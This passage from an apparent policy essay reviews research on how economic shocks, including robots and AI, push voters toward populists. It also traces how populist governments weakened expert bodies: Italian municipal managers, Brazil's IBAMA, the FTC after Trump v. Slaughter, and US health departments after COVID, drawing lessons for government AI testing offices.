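Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 legislative elections in 15 West European countries between 1988 and 2007, when China's share of those countries' manufacturing imports grew from about 1 to about 7 percent. Using Chinese imports to the United States as an instrument for exposure, they found that more exposed regions moved to the right in general and toward nationalist and radical-right parties in particular. Service workers and public employees, whose jobs Chinese goods did not directly threaten, reacted much as factory workers did, which suggests that a revolt can spread well beyond the people who lose work.

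Robots are a closer precedent for AI. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) covers 83 elections in 14 West European countries from the early 1990s to 2016. It uses the pace at which the same industries installed robots in other countries as an instrument for each country's own robot adoption. When a region's exposure over the two years before an election was one standard deviation higher, the radical right's share of the vote was 1.8 percentage points higher. That is a large effect for parties whose average share was 5.7 percent, though far from a landslide.

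Regional figures cannot show which people changed their votes. Current occupation is also a poor guide to who has been exposed to automation, because a car worker who loses his job to a robot and becomes a janitor would look safe. Anelli and colleagues addressed these problems in three steps.

1. From employment data of the early 1990s, they estimated how likely a person of a given age, sex, education and region was to work in each occupation.
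2. They multiplied each of these probabilities by a score for how easily machines could do the job, and added up the results.
3. They multiplied the total by the growth in the country's stock of robots.

This measure also covers young people who would once have been hired at the car plant but now are not. Among roughly 100,000 survey respondents, a one-standard-deviation rise in personal exposure increased the probability of a radical-right vote by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points when the exposure score was based on workers' own perceptions of the threat. In the version published in 2021, the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure was 3.5 points, according to Bocconi University.

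Anelli and colleagues found no overall gain for left-wing parties, even though the left promises to compensate people who lose out. Mainstream parties on both the left and the right lost support. One explanation is that after years of tight budgets, voters stopped believing they would be compensated, while the radical right offered to protect their jobs and way of life. Unions, which had linked factory workers to the left, also weakened as factories cut staff.

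Some scholars attribute the same votes to a cultural backlash against immigration and liberal values. Anelli and colleagues tested this by comparing people of the same occupational class with similar values and similar attitudes to gay rights. About three quarters of the effect of robots on the radical-right vote remained. This comparison may understate the effect, since losing a job can itself change a person's values.

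Colantone and Stanig (2019) argue in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* that a key reason for these parties' success is governments' failure to deal with the unequal effects of economic shocks. If they are right, a government could prevent much of a revolt over AI by compensating the losers early. Colantone is fairly hopeful that this could work for automation, because the firms that adopt robots are successful and their profits could pay for redistribution. But the government would have to tax those profits, and in Hammond's scenario tax revenue falls.

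### After financial crises

Financial crises also unsettle politics, though perhaps not for as long. Autor and colleagues cite research by Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, who found that voting in Congress grows more polarized after such crises, but only temporarily. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2016) associate financial crises with smaller government majorities, more divided parliaments and more protest. These changes would reduce state capacity even if no populist took office. A government with a thin majority has little time or political capital for subjects that few of its members care about, and AI testing could easily be one of them.

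Researchers disagree about whether automation can be as disruptive. Guiso and coauthors argue that it matters less for populism than financial crises do, because it creates winners as well as losers. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, answer that the losers change their politics considerably and the winners hardly at all. Their survey experiment with 4,284 American workers measured attitudes and intentions rather than votes.

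### Populist votes and trust in experts

None of the election results shows that voters turned against expert agencies. Anelli and colleagues rated parties as more nationalist if their manifestos gave more support to the national way of life, traditional morality, and law and order, and more strongly opposed multiculturalism. A party could score high on all of these and still want strict safety tests for machines. Autor and colleagues used campaign donors to estimate how conservative or liberal each legislator was. Neither method measures what voters think of a regulator's findings.

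There is more evidence on trust in government. Europeans more exposed to robots were less satisfied with their government and with how democracy worked in their country, and felt less able to influence politics. Anelli and colleagues also cite work by Algan and coauthors and others that associates economic insecurity with lower trust in political institutions. But people can be dissatisfied with a government without denying its legitimacy, and may distrust parliament while trusting the laboratory that tests their drinking water.

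In one part of their experiment, Golin and Rauh told some workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation within ten years. Some of these workers read that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, and others that it reflected the opinions of people in jobs like theirs, though the figures came from the same data. Workers reacted only slightly more strongly when they thought the figure came from their peers. Bad news about their jobs evidently did not make them dismiss a figure just because it came from experts. But accepting a statistic is a much smaller step than accepting an agency's decision to keep a popular product off the market.

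Lower trust in government could weaken oversight even if people aren't hostile to experts. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, surveyed 2,977 Americans and found that those who trusted the government were more likely to support regulating and taxing firms. This correlation could have other causes, but if job losses lower trust, they may also lower support for regulating AI companies, even among people who are angry at those companies.

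Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc found in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that the offshoring of jobs makes Americans more likely to favor leaders who seem less constrained by rules and more willing to use force and divisive policies. A leader elected to ignore rules could endanger an agency's independence, which depends on politicians following rules, even if the voters have no opinion about experts. How far populists in office actually weaken that independence depends on more than what their voters wanted.

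### When people know that a machine took the job

Baccini and colleagues found a larger effect for offshoring than for automation. In an experiment with 3,505 Americans, layoffs due to technology raised demand for a populist response less than layoffs due to offshoring did. They contrast the political fury over a furnace plant in Indianapolis that planned to move jobs abroad with the quiet reception of a grocery warehouse in Ohio where more than a thousand robots pack orders. They argue that the reactions differ because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers, whereas automation does not. Respondents who believed that offshoring mostly hurt white workers were the most likely to react to it with populist views, and no such pattern appeared for automation.

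Ladreit's experiment isolated the effect of knowing that automation caused a layoff. All participants read a news story about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its staff. One version gave no reason, and in another the company was replacing workers with machines. Learning the reason did not change people's policy preferences on average. It made them more anxious about automation's effect on American jobs in general, but not on their own, and more inclined to think the company was justified.

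People who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them before responded differently. They were more likely than others to favor tariffs and limits on immigration when the story gave no cause, but not when it named machines as the cause. Ladreit concludes that some of the hostility to trade and immigrants that follows automation arises because people are mistaken about who or what took the jobs. This finding is less secure than the average result because it concerns a subgroup. Anelli and colleagues describe a psychological study that points the opposite way. Its participants proposed laying off more immigrants when the reason for layoffs was automation than when it was an unspecified restructuring.

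If workers do mistakenly blame foreigners for jobs lost to robots, that helps explain why robots shifted votes toward nationalists in Europe but provoked so little anger in American experiments. A laid-off machinist is seldom told that a robot replaced him. He knows that his job is gone, and a politician may tell him that foreigners are to blame.

Job losses from AI may play out differently, because employers and newspapers name AI constantly. Anger would then be more likely to fall on the technology and its makers. A few companies and their very rich founders own the leading AI systems, and a populist could cast them as the corrupt elite, which is harder to do with warehouse robots. Ladreit cites an experiment by Wu in which reading about automation increased demand for limits on companies' use of new technology. Voters who react this way might well want stricter rules for AI, though not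 necessarily more safety testing.

People also respond more strongly to a threat to their own jobs than to a story about somebody else's. On average, workers in Golin and Rauh's survey put their chance of losing their jobs to automation within ten years at 35 percent. Some then learned that people in their occupation thought the risk was much higher than they did. Those with a gap of 50 points or more wanted income taxes about 4 points higher and a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) roughly twice as large. Workers who got bad news were also more interested in joining a union and more likely to place themselves on the left. These workers wanted more from the state rather than revolting against it.

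They also became less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, whereas exposure to Chinese imports had raised actual turnout. Survey answers given minutes after bad news are weaker evidence than a decade of voting across whole districts. Both experiments also took place before most people had used an AI chatbot, so Ladreit's respondents, who did not feel personally threatened in 2022, might answer differently now.

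### The AI shock so far

By late 2026, an "AI-driven layoff wave" had yet to appear, according to Goldman Sachs economists cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). They expected little hiring or firing through 2027, and a larger effect from AI after that. They also warned that the full effect might not show until a recession, because employers cut routine jobs sharply in past recessions and did not bring them back.

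The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. From January to October 2026, American employers cited AI for 121,401 cuts, about a fifth of the total and nearly as many as they blamed on economic conditions. The pace had fallen steeply by October, which accounted for only 1,265 of the AI-related cuts.

Job cuts attributed to AI can be roughly compared with job losses from robots. The average West European region in Anelli and colleagues' data added 7.6 robots a year for every 100,000 workers. They cite an American estimate that each additional robot reduces local employment by about six people, which would make 46 lost jobs a year per 100,000 workers. If the United States has about 160 million people in work, the cuts that employers attributed to AI come to about 76 per 100,000. This does not mean AI has already done more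 damage than robots did, because an announced cut is not a net loss of employment, American estimates may not fit Europe, and researchers in Germany found that new service jobs made up for the factory jobs that robots eliminated. But the comparison suggests that votes can shift long before mass unemployment.

Layoff counts leave out people whom employers never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", does not present this as a general collapse. The cause of the gap is disputed. Companies also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people a few years earlier, and either could produce a similar gap if it affected the same occupations.

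An employer's claim that AI caused a layoff does not prove that it did. Kate Fortmueller, who researches labor in film and television, told Cameron that chief executives often seem to use AI as a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Workers who lose their jobs to a weak economy or a bad acquisition may therefore blame AI. Ladreit describes the opposite mistake, in which workers who lost their jobs to robots may have blamed foreigners. If workers now blame AI for job losses it didn't cause, a revolt over AI could be larger than the losses it did cause would explain.

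A revolt might also limit those losses. Cameron describes an analysis by the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek. In one of its scenarios, regulation and public skepticism slow the adoption of AI enough to keep its effect on jobs manageable.

### Office workers and factory workers

Chinese imports and robots mostly hit factory workers, while today's AI systems also threaten much office work. Predictions of how office workers would vote after such losses rest largely on inference, but these workers differ from factory workers in ways that affect the forecast.

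One difference is geographic. Factories cluster, and when one closes, the town's shops and tax base suffer too. Office jobs exist nearly everywhere, and many of the best are in large cities with other employers. Job losses among office workers might therefore devastate fewer districts and leave fewer legislators focused on a single grievance. They could still shift votes a little across the whole country, which a comparison between regions would miss.

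In the United States, office workers are also more likely than factory workers to have degrees and vote Democratic, and many live in racially mixed cities. The China shock helped liberal Democrats in places without a white majority, and bad news about automation moved Golin and Rauh's respondents to the left. A revolt by office workers could thus favor left-wing populists, who direct their anger at corporations and might be willing to regulate them. That outcome is not assured, though, because many of the European factory workers who turned to the radical right came from groups that had once been loyal to the left.

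Factory workers had unions to give them a political voice, and a plant closure was a visible event they could protest against. Most American office workers have no union, and a graduate whose hundred job applications go unanswered has no such event to protest against. Older professionals can make themselves heard more easily because they know journalists and officials and belong to associations that lobby, but they were also less worried about losing their jobs. Among the best-paid tenth of workers in Golin and Rauh's survey, those under 40 saw nearly a 50 percent chance of losing their jobs to automation, while older ones saw less than a 30 percent chance.

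A slump in technical hiring could ease the staff shortage in AI oversight, since a government salary looks better when companies are not recruiting. The benefit would probably be small at first, because the people who cannot find work are mostly beginners and a testing office needs experienced engineers.

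## Expert agencies under populist governments

Populist politicians may weaken expert agencies, the public bodies whose authority rests on technical knowledge, even if their voters have nothing against those agencies. This is hard to show because places that elect populists often had troubled governments beforehand, so a bad record under a populist may only continue an earlier decline. Italian towns offer a way around this problem because there are thousands of them and many of their elections are close.

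### Italian towns with close elections

If a populist wins the mayor's office in one town by half a point and loses it in another by half a point, luck probably decided both results. Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni, in *A Costly Commitment*, compared towns on either side of that line, a method known as a regression discontinuity design. Let M be the populist's vote share minus that of the strongest other candidate, and let Y be an outcome such as staff turnover. The effect of electing a populist is the jump in the average of Y where M crosses zero:

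τ = lim(M↓0) E[Y | M] − lim(M↑0) E[Y | M]

The researchers fit one line through the towns where the populist narrowly won and another through those where the populist narrowly lost, giving the closest races the most weight. The estimate is the gap between the two lines at a margin of zero (M = 0). For staff turnover, they used races decided by less than about 8.5 points.

Their data cover more than 8,000 municipalities between 1998 and 2020. They took their list of populist parties from an academic database, which includes the League, the Five Star Movement, Brothers of Italy and, until 2018, Silvio Berlusconi's Forza Italia. A populist ran against at least one non-populist in 7,897 elections and won 2,164 of them. The staffing results concern managers, the senior officials who carry out the mayor's decisions and run the town's finances and personnel.

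| Outcome | Average | Effect of electing a populist |
|---|---|---|
| Managers leaving or joining in a year, divided by all managers | 0.23 | +0.13 |
| Managers with a university degree | 44% | −13.1 points |
| Public contracts that cost more than agreed | 9% | +5.3 points |
| Old debts paid off, relative to new ones | 1.03 | −0.05 |

A fifth outcome, the growth of new debt, also worsened slightly, but that estimate failed several checks.

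The staffing effects are large in percentage terms but involve few people. Only 15 percent of Italian municipalities have managers, and half of those have four or fewer. In a town with four managers, the effect is about one extra departure or arrival every two years. But an AI testing office also depends on a few senior people, and losing one could set it back considerably.

Managers might leave because they dislike the new mayor or because the mayor pushes them out. Bellodi and colleagues sorted departures by official reason and found that forced departures rose while voluntary ones hardly changed. However, the largest increase was in departures for "other reasons", which could include either kind.

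The study has other limits. A degree is a crude measure of competence. Populist winners were 12 percentage points less likely than other winners to be incumbents, and any new mayor may want new managers, although the results held up when the researchers compared only newcomers. The researchers also tested for jumps at margins where there should be none, such as a 10-point win. Depending on the method, 17 to 22 percent of those tests found a jump, which is more than chance should produce, but none of these margins produced jumps in four or more outcomes at once. I would therefore trust the direction of the results more than their exact size.

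The effects on ordinary staff were much smaller, and turnover among them, if anything, fell. Towns generally hire these staff through competitive examinations and give them permanent contracts. Mayors have full discretion over managers on temporary contracts, whose share rose from 16 percent in 2003 to 25 percent in 2019. Mayors can dismiss a permanent manager only for serious failures, but they can encourage one to leave by taking away the manager's duties.

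### Why a populist might prefer a less expert official

Morelli and Sasso (2020), in *Bureaucrats under Populism*, explain such replacements with a model that does not assume populists are foolish or hostile to learning. In the model, voters who distrust politicians want simple promises that they can see being kept. A leader who has made such a promise wants to follow the same policy whatever the circumstances, and so has a reason to replace an expert who points out that circumstances have changed.

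In the model, a policy is a number x between 0 and 1. The right policy, ω, varies at random over the same range. A competent official knows ω before choosing x, while a less competent one learns it only afterwards. Both lose (x − ω)² from choosing the wrong policy, and both gain R if they keep the job. The populist always wants x = 1.

Suppose the officials face a single decision and will keep their jobs only if they choose 1, as the leader wants. The uninformed official would otherwise guess ½, for an expected loss of 1/12. Choosing 1 raises the expected loss by ¼, to 1/3, so this official obeys if the job is worth more than ¼. The expert knows ω and would lose nothing by choosing it, so obeying adds a loss of (1 − ω)², which is larger the more wrong the leader is. If the job is worth 0.36, the uninformed official always obeys, but the expert obeys only when ω is at least 0.4.

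For AI, 0 could stand for banning a model and 1 for releasing it without any restriction, with the leader having promised unrestricted release. The expert goes along with the promise for fairly harmless models but defies it for the most dangerous ones, the ones her office exists to catch. She then loses her job, and her replacement may always obey. He may do so even if he doesn't believe in the leader, because he knows too little to see the harm in obeying.

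The expert has a reason to feign loyalty when the first round is followed by an election and a second round. If she chooses the leader's policy now, she may still be in her post when the next government takes office. Morelli and Sasso find that this becomes more tempting the more likely a populist is to be paired with a loyalist later. An expert may even feign loyalty under a leader who wants honest advice, if a populist seems likely to win the next election. The prospect of a populist government could therefore distort an agency's work before the election.

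Feigned loyalty would not show up in the Italian data, because the same people with the same degrees would still be in their jobs, only giving worse advice. To notice it in an AI testing office, an observer would have to compare the office's findings with those of outside testers.

In the model, populists also replace more officials where most are experts, while their opponents replace more where most are loyalists. High turnover after an election can therefore mean that a government is restoring an agency's expertise. But this takes time. In *Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee 2025), voters demand the replacement of experienced public servants with novices, who gain experience only slowly. One drawback is that novices are worse at detecting emergencies, which is the main job of a body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

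### IBAMA under Bolsonaro

Brazil's federal environmental agency, IBAMA, fines people for illegal logging, burning and mining, and can embargo illegally cleared land. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, had campaigned on a promise to end what he called an "industry of fines". According to Congresso em Foco, soon after the election, farmers whom IBAMA had fined for clearing Atlantic forest asked the agency and the environment minister, Ricardo Salles, to act on that promise. Federal prosecutors later investigated why IBAMA's president had shelved a series of such fines.

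In April 2019, Bolsonaro told landowners that he had instructed Salles "to clean out" IBAMA and its sister agency for protected areas, ICMBio, according to South Africa Today's *Brazil's conserved areas at grave risk*. He said he had also told Salles to have employees explain the rules to offenders instead of fining them. The Rio Times reported that his government cut IBAMA's funding and installed managers who favored softer tactics. *Pushing the Whole Lot Through* (2021), a hostile review of the government's second year, accuses the government of subordinating IBAMA to the army and persecuting civil servants.

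Fines fell quickly, with deforestation fines down 34 percent for the period from January 1 to May 15, 2019, according to Branford and Borges's *Brazil guts environmental agencies, clears way for unchecked deforestation*. IBAMA issued 11,914 fines of all kinds in 2019 and 9,516 in 2020. The pandemic may explain part of the later decline, since inspectors had to travel, but it cannot explain the drop in early 2019. Deforestation was rising, so the drop in fines did not reflect fewer offenses. Rita Portela, a biologist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, says in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Weakened legislation* that fines normally increase when violations do.

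The government defended its approach by saying it wanted fines to be paid. It introduced conciliation hearings, where offenders could settle before a case went further, and in 2022 it issued a decree that raised the amounts. The environment ministry told CNN that the hearings made collection more efficient (*Bolsonaro appears to be taking tougher stance on protecting the environment*, 2022). Unpaid fines were a real problem, and they have remained one since Bolsonaro left office. But it is hard to call the agency more efficient when it also issued fewer fines as deforestation increased.

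IBAMA's staffing decline began before Bolsonaro took office. *From Lula to Bolsonaro* (Carvalho, September 2020) reported that the agency had hired nobody since 2014 and that its staff had shrunk by up to 55 percent. According to Brasil de Fato (2025), Brazil had about 1,800 environmental enforcement agents in 2009 and 630 in 2021, and the collapse in enforcement intensified from 2019. Earlier governments had thus left Bolsonaro an understaffed agency, though they had not campaigned against it as he did.

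### What came back after 2023

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023, and his government revived the plan against Amazon deforestation that Bolsonaro's government had abolished. IBAMA's new head, Rodrigo Agostinho, told Mongabay in *We're getting back on track* (2025) that the agency had gone four years without using satellite images to impose embargoes and had now resumed doing so "with full force". Embargoes based on satellite images need far fewer inspectors than those that require a trip into the forest.

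| | Earlier | Under Bolsonaro | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agents | about 1,800 (2009) | 630 (2021) | 771 (June 2025) |
| Violation notices in a year | 19,645 (2010) | 8,391 (2021) | 15,955 (2025) |
| Amazon forest cleared in a year | 4,571 km² (2012) | about 11,600 km² (2022) | 3,335 km² (2026) |

The figures for agents and for notices up to 2021 come from Brasil de Fato. The 2025 number of notices comes from a study by Transparency International's Brazilian branch, which Folha de Pernambuco's *Transparência Internacional* summarized in November 2026, and it may not match Brasil de Fato's counts exactly. The deforestation figures come from Superinteressante's *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível*, except the 2022 figure, which is calculated from the reported fall of 71.2 percent in four years. Each deforestation figure covers the twelve months to July,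 and the latest is the lowest since satellite monitoring began in 1988.

Deforestation fell by almost three quarters while the number of IBAMA agents rose by about a fifth. Other factors also affect deforestation, so the decline was not all due to IBAMA. Still, much of the damage under Bolsonaro seems to have come from orders not to use IBAMA's existing capacity, and a new government could reverse those orders in weeks.

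The staff shortage has been much harder to fix, and in one crucial area, the judging of violation notices, it has worsened under a president friendly to the agency. In 2024 IBAMA had filled only 52.6 percent of the permanent posts the law provides for. The group that examines and judges violation notices shrank from 233 people in October 2024 to 113 in May 2026, and only 28 of those 113 did only that work. In 2025 IBAMA judged 3,460 cases, about one for every five notices it issued. Between 2020 and 2024 it collected 1.45 billion reais in fines and let 1.65 billion expire. In September 2026, 800 people who had passed the entrance examinations for IBAMA and ICMBio were still waiting for jobs, according to *Concursados do Ibama e ICMBio cobram a chamada de 800 aprovados* (Sousa 2026).

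An AI testing office would probably recover just as unevenly. A new minister could let it publish its findings again on the first day, but rebuilding a team that knows how to test the newest models might take longer than the minister's term. The office would also have no equivalent of the satellite images that helped IBAMA, which record forest clearing even when no inspector is on duty, because an unreleased model's capabilities may be known only to the company developing it.

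### Commissioners and staff in the United States

The American changes of 2025 and 2026 affected both the heads of independent commissions and career staff across the federal government, two groups with different legal protections.

In 1914, Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct in office. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026), the dismissal letters contained no allegation of misconduct and gave as the only reason that the commissioners' service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

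One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. Lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld these same limits. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overturned the precedent. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him under threat of dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court counted writing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court as executive power.

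The ruling decided only the FTC's case, but CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* counts more than two dozen bodies whose members have similar protection. The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in her post while her case continues. It cited the central bank's distinct history and, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), found that the administration had not let Cook argue her case before firing her.

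The administration argues that presidential control makes agencies answerable to voters, who can remove a president but not a commissioner. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only officials whom the president can dismiss "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026) argues that the old rule let officials make policy, enforce it and judge disputes with no meaningful check on their power. Presidents of either party can use the new rule, so the next president can dismiss Trump's appointees.

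Critics answer that Congress is also elected and wrote the limits into law. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong" and accused the majority of letting presidents defy the laws they must carry out. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote a concurring opinion, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had expected presidents to control them. Congress would now probably need enough votes to override a veto to take those powers back.

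The democratic argument seems to me much stronger for decisions than for findings. An elected president has a good claim to decide how much risk from AI the country should accept, but winning an election doesn't qualify him to judge whether a model can help design a pathogen. The ruling does not separate decisions from findings, and an official who can lose her job over one can also lose it over the other.

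For career staff, the main change is a new employment category called Schedule Policy/Career. An executive order of January 2025 revived the idea from Trump's first term, and the government's personnel office estimated that it would apply to about 50,000 positions that influence policy. Officials in these jobs would lose most of their protection against dismissal. The administration says managers need to be able to remove officials who perform badly or obstruct an elected government's program. Unions and other opponents fear a return to hiring and firing by party loyalty. In the Italian towns, populist mayors replaced managers they had discretion over but left ordinary staff largely alone. The American plan would give political leaders more of that discretion over thousands of officials who are now protected.

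The administration also cut the whole federal workforce during 2025 by offering paid leave to employees who agreed to resign, dismissing recent hires, and laying off others. In August the head of the personnel office expected about 300,000 fewer employees by December and said most would have left voluntarily, though some of them may have resigned to avoid being laid off. Resignation offers also tend to attract people who can easily find other work, and in AI those are the people a testing office most needs to keep.

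*Slaughter* may apply to these employees too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion was broad enough that it might give the president control over virtually all federal employees, though other precedents still protect them. The Congressional Research Service lists civil service tenure among the questions the Court left open. Before the ruling, the Court had let Trump remove members of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal workers who say they were unlawfully dismissed.

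### What protected agencies and what failed

Fixed terms and a bipartisan board protected the FTC for 90 years and then failed within months, because both depended on a limit on the president's power to fire commissioners. Boards might still help if Congress required a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. That could be worse than political control for an agency that has to respond to a dangerous AI model within days.

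An AI regulator that could bind companies would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from dismissal. The Court left open the possibility of protecting members of an agency that exercises no executive power. A board that only tested models and published results might qualify, but it would depend on others to act on its findings. The Commerce Department's AI testing center has never had a commission's protections.

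Courts were slow even when they helped. Slaughter won in the lower courts but spent most of the fifteen months before the final ruling out of office. Brazil's courts and prosecutors examined several of Bolsonaro's environmental measures, but one judge halted a hearing on his changes to the national environmental council by asking for more time, when the vote was four to none against the government's decree. Brazil's federal audit court has also constrained Lula's IBAMA. In 2025 it objected to a program that let offenders fund environmental projects instead of paying fines, because the money bypassed the treasury. IBAMA restored the program in February 2026 only in a narrower form, as Folhapress' *Ibama restringe programa de conversão de multas após cobrança do TCU* (2026) reports.

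The effect of reputation is harder to assess. The Federal Reserve's standing may have influenced the justices, but they cited history as their reason, and the dissenters asked why only an agency that makes monetary policy should escape the rule. Bolsonaro weakened IBAMA even though it was well known abroad.

Outside allies did not stop him either, but they kept a record. Campaigners counted fines in public databases, and journalists obtained staffing figures through Brazil's access-to-information law. Human Rights Watch (2021) found that tips from forest residents became more important as field agents grew scarcer, and that those residents faced greater danger as a result. This work could not replace inspectors, but it meant the next government knew what it had to repair.

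### Elections, leaders and unrest

Riots and strikes play almost no part in these cases. In Italy the damage followed elections, but the comparison starts on election day, so it cannot show whether unrest brought the populists close to winning. In Brazil an election gave Bolsonaro the opportunity to attack IBAMA, but he did so because he had promised to and landowners wanted him to keep his promises. The next elected government reversed much of the damage. In the United States, Trump chose to fire the commissioners, and the Supreme Court had been developing the legal doctrine that allowed it since at least 2010, under presidents of both parties.

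Unrest over AI would therefore threaten AI testers mainly through the leader it put in power and what that leader had promised. Bolsonaro targeted an agency whose ordinary work obstructed his supporters. A populist who won by attacking AI companies might find testers useful and give them more money. Conflict would start when they reported that a hated AI system was safe. In Morelli and Sasso's model, an honest expert is inconvenient whether the leader has promised unrestricted release or a total ban.

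## American public health agencies after COVID-19

Unlike Italy's municipal managers or Brazil's environmental inspectors, American health officials faced both fury from part of the public and politicians who wanted to limit their power, so their experience helps to separate the damage done by each. Nearly the whole country also trusted them when the pandemic began, which few AI testers could claim.

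American states have the legal power to close schools or require masks, and about 2,500 state and local health departments do most public health work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a federal agency, tracks diseases, gives money to those departments and recommends what doctors, schools and the public should do. During the pandemic, governors and local health officers therefore issued most of the orders, often based on the CDC's advice.

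### How health officials became a party issue

At the start of the pandemic, 85 percent of Americans, including 90 percent of Republicans, trusted the CDC to provide reliable information, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* by KFF, a health policy research organization. By September 2023, trust among Republicans had fallen to 40 percent.

Most people had no reason to think about their local health department until it closed their workplace or their child's school. *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Ward, Stone and colleagues) collected accounts from officials who had been trusted neighbors and were suddenly seen as attacking personal liberty. They often had to defend policies they had no authority to decide, especially in rural areas. When a policy seemed to have led to an official's departure, it was most often a mask mandate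 or a combination of several restrictions.

The advice also kept changing. In February 2020 the CDC told healthy people that they did not need masks, and in April it recommended cloth ones. In May 2021 it said vaccinated people could take their masks off in most indoor places, and in July it asked them to put them back on wherever the virus was spreading quickly. These changes had scientific reasons, such as the discovery that people without symptoms spread the disease, but anyone who had lost income by following the earlier advice could easily conclude that the experts were guessing.

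Politicians then gave voters cues about which side to take. When President Trump announced the mask recommendation in April 2020, he added that he did not expect to wear one himself. Birkhead and colleagues found that governors also divided by party. *Learning from Crisis*, by Anderson, Albright and colleagues, compared the number of public health bills state legislatures considered with the states' hospitalization rates, case counts and votes in the 2020 election. Only the vote was clearly related to the number of bills, with legislatures considering more in states that favored Joe Biden.

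Changing advice cannot explain the loss of trust by itself. Democrats received the same advice, and 88 percent of them still trusted the CDC in September 2023 (KFF, 2026). Republicans may have minded the restrictions more from the beginning, or they may have followed politicians who did. Both explanations are probably partly right, and polls cannot easily distinguish them.

### Harassment and departures

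Ward and colleagues studied harassment that occurred between March 2020 and January 2021. They used a survey sent to all 2,430 local health departments in the country and compiled news reports about officials who had left their jobs or come close to leaving.

Of the 583 departments that answered, 57 percent reported harassment, and 43 percent said people had targeted their leader. Most of this was abuse on social media or hostile messages. Leaders of 55 departments had received direct threats to themselves or their families, 42 had had their personal details published by opponents, and 12 had faced demonstrations at their homes. Only 24 percent of departments responded, and the true rates could be lower if departments that had experienced harassment were more likely to respond.

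Other surveys suggest that leaders were harassed much more often than their staff. According to *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials*, 23 percent of public health workers in a 2021 survey felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their jobs, compared with about 40 percent of leaders. *Harassment targeting local public health associated with dire outcomes* (2022), published by NACCHO, the association of local health departments, put the figure at almost one in six for local employees.

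Ward and colleagues identified 222 officials nationwide who left during those ten months. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 lost their jobs and the rest left in other ways. News reports mentioned harassment in 36 percent of the departures.

The evidence that threats drove these officials out is weak. Of the 30 officials in the news reports who had received direct threats, only ten left their posts. That fraction is a poor guide to threatened officials in general, because the researchers left out officials who stayed and whose departure had never been in question. But the survey shows a similar pattern. In it, 88 departments reported direct threats against someone on their staff, but only 25 had lost a leader because of political pressure or conflict. Officials who resigned complained that politicians and the public had ignored their expertise, and that they lacked the money and staff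 to do what the public expected.

Harassment can damage an agency even if its targets stay. NACCHO found that harassed workers were more likely than others to intend to resign. Ward and colleagues cite an April 2021 CDC survey of more than 26,000 public health workers, in which about half had symptoms of a mental health condition and 37 percent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The pandemic's workload must account for some of these symptoms, since most of the workers surveyed had not been harassed.

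Some of the pressure came from inside government. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* examined news articles from 2020 to 2023 and distinguished harassment by the public from harassment by elected officials, such as state legislators. The public was responsible for the more alarming incidents. One man asked a sheriff to supply weapons and a venue for a duel with the local health officer, and a motorist twice tried to run an official off the road. But elected officials, unlike members of the public, can cut a health department's budget or dismiss its director.

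### Turnover and emergency money

Between 2017 and 2021, 46 percent of state and local public health employees left their jobs, according to a *Health Affairs* study summarized in *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left* (McDill, 2023). Among employees aged 35 or under, 74 percent left. The researchers warned that departures could reach 57 percent of the workforce by 2025 if the trend continued.

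These numbers make the pandemic look more destructive than it was. Wei, Goodman and Bather (2025) point out in *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends* that turnover was already high, with about a third of these employees having quit between 2014 and 2017. Assuming a steady rate within each period, about 12.6 percent of the remaining staff left each year in the earlier period and 14.3 percent in the later one, which includes more than two years before COVID-19. The pandemic could have raised turnover sharply in its first year without changing the four-year average much, but most of the 46 percent would probably have left anyway.

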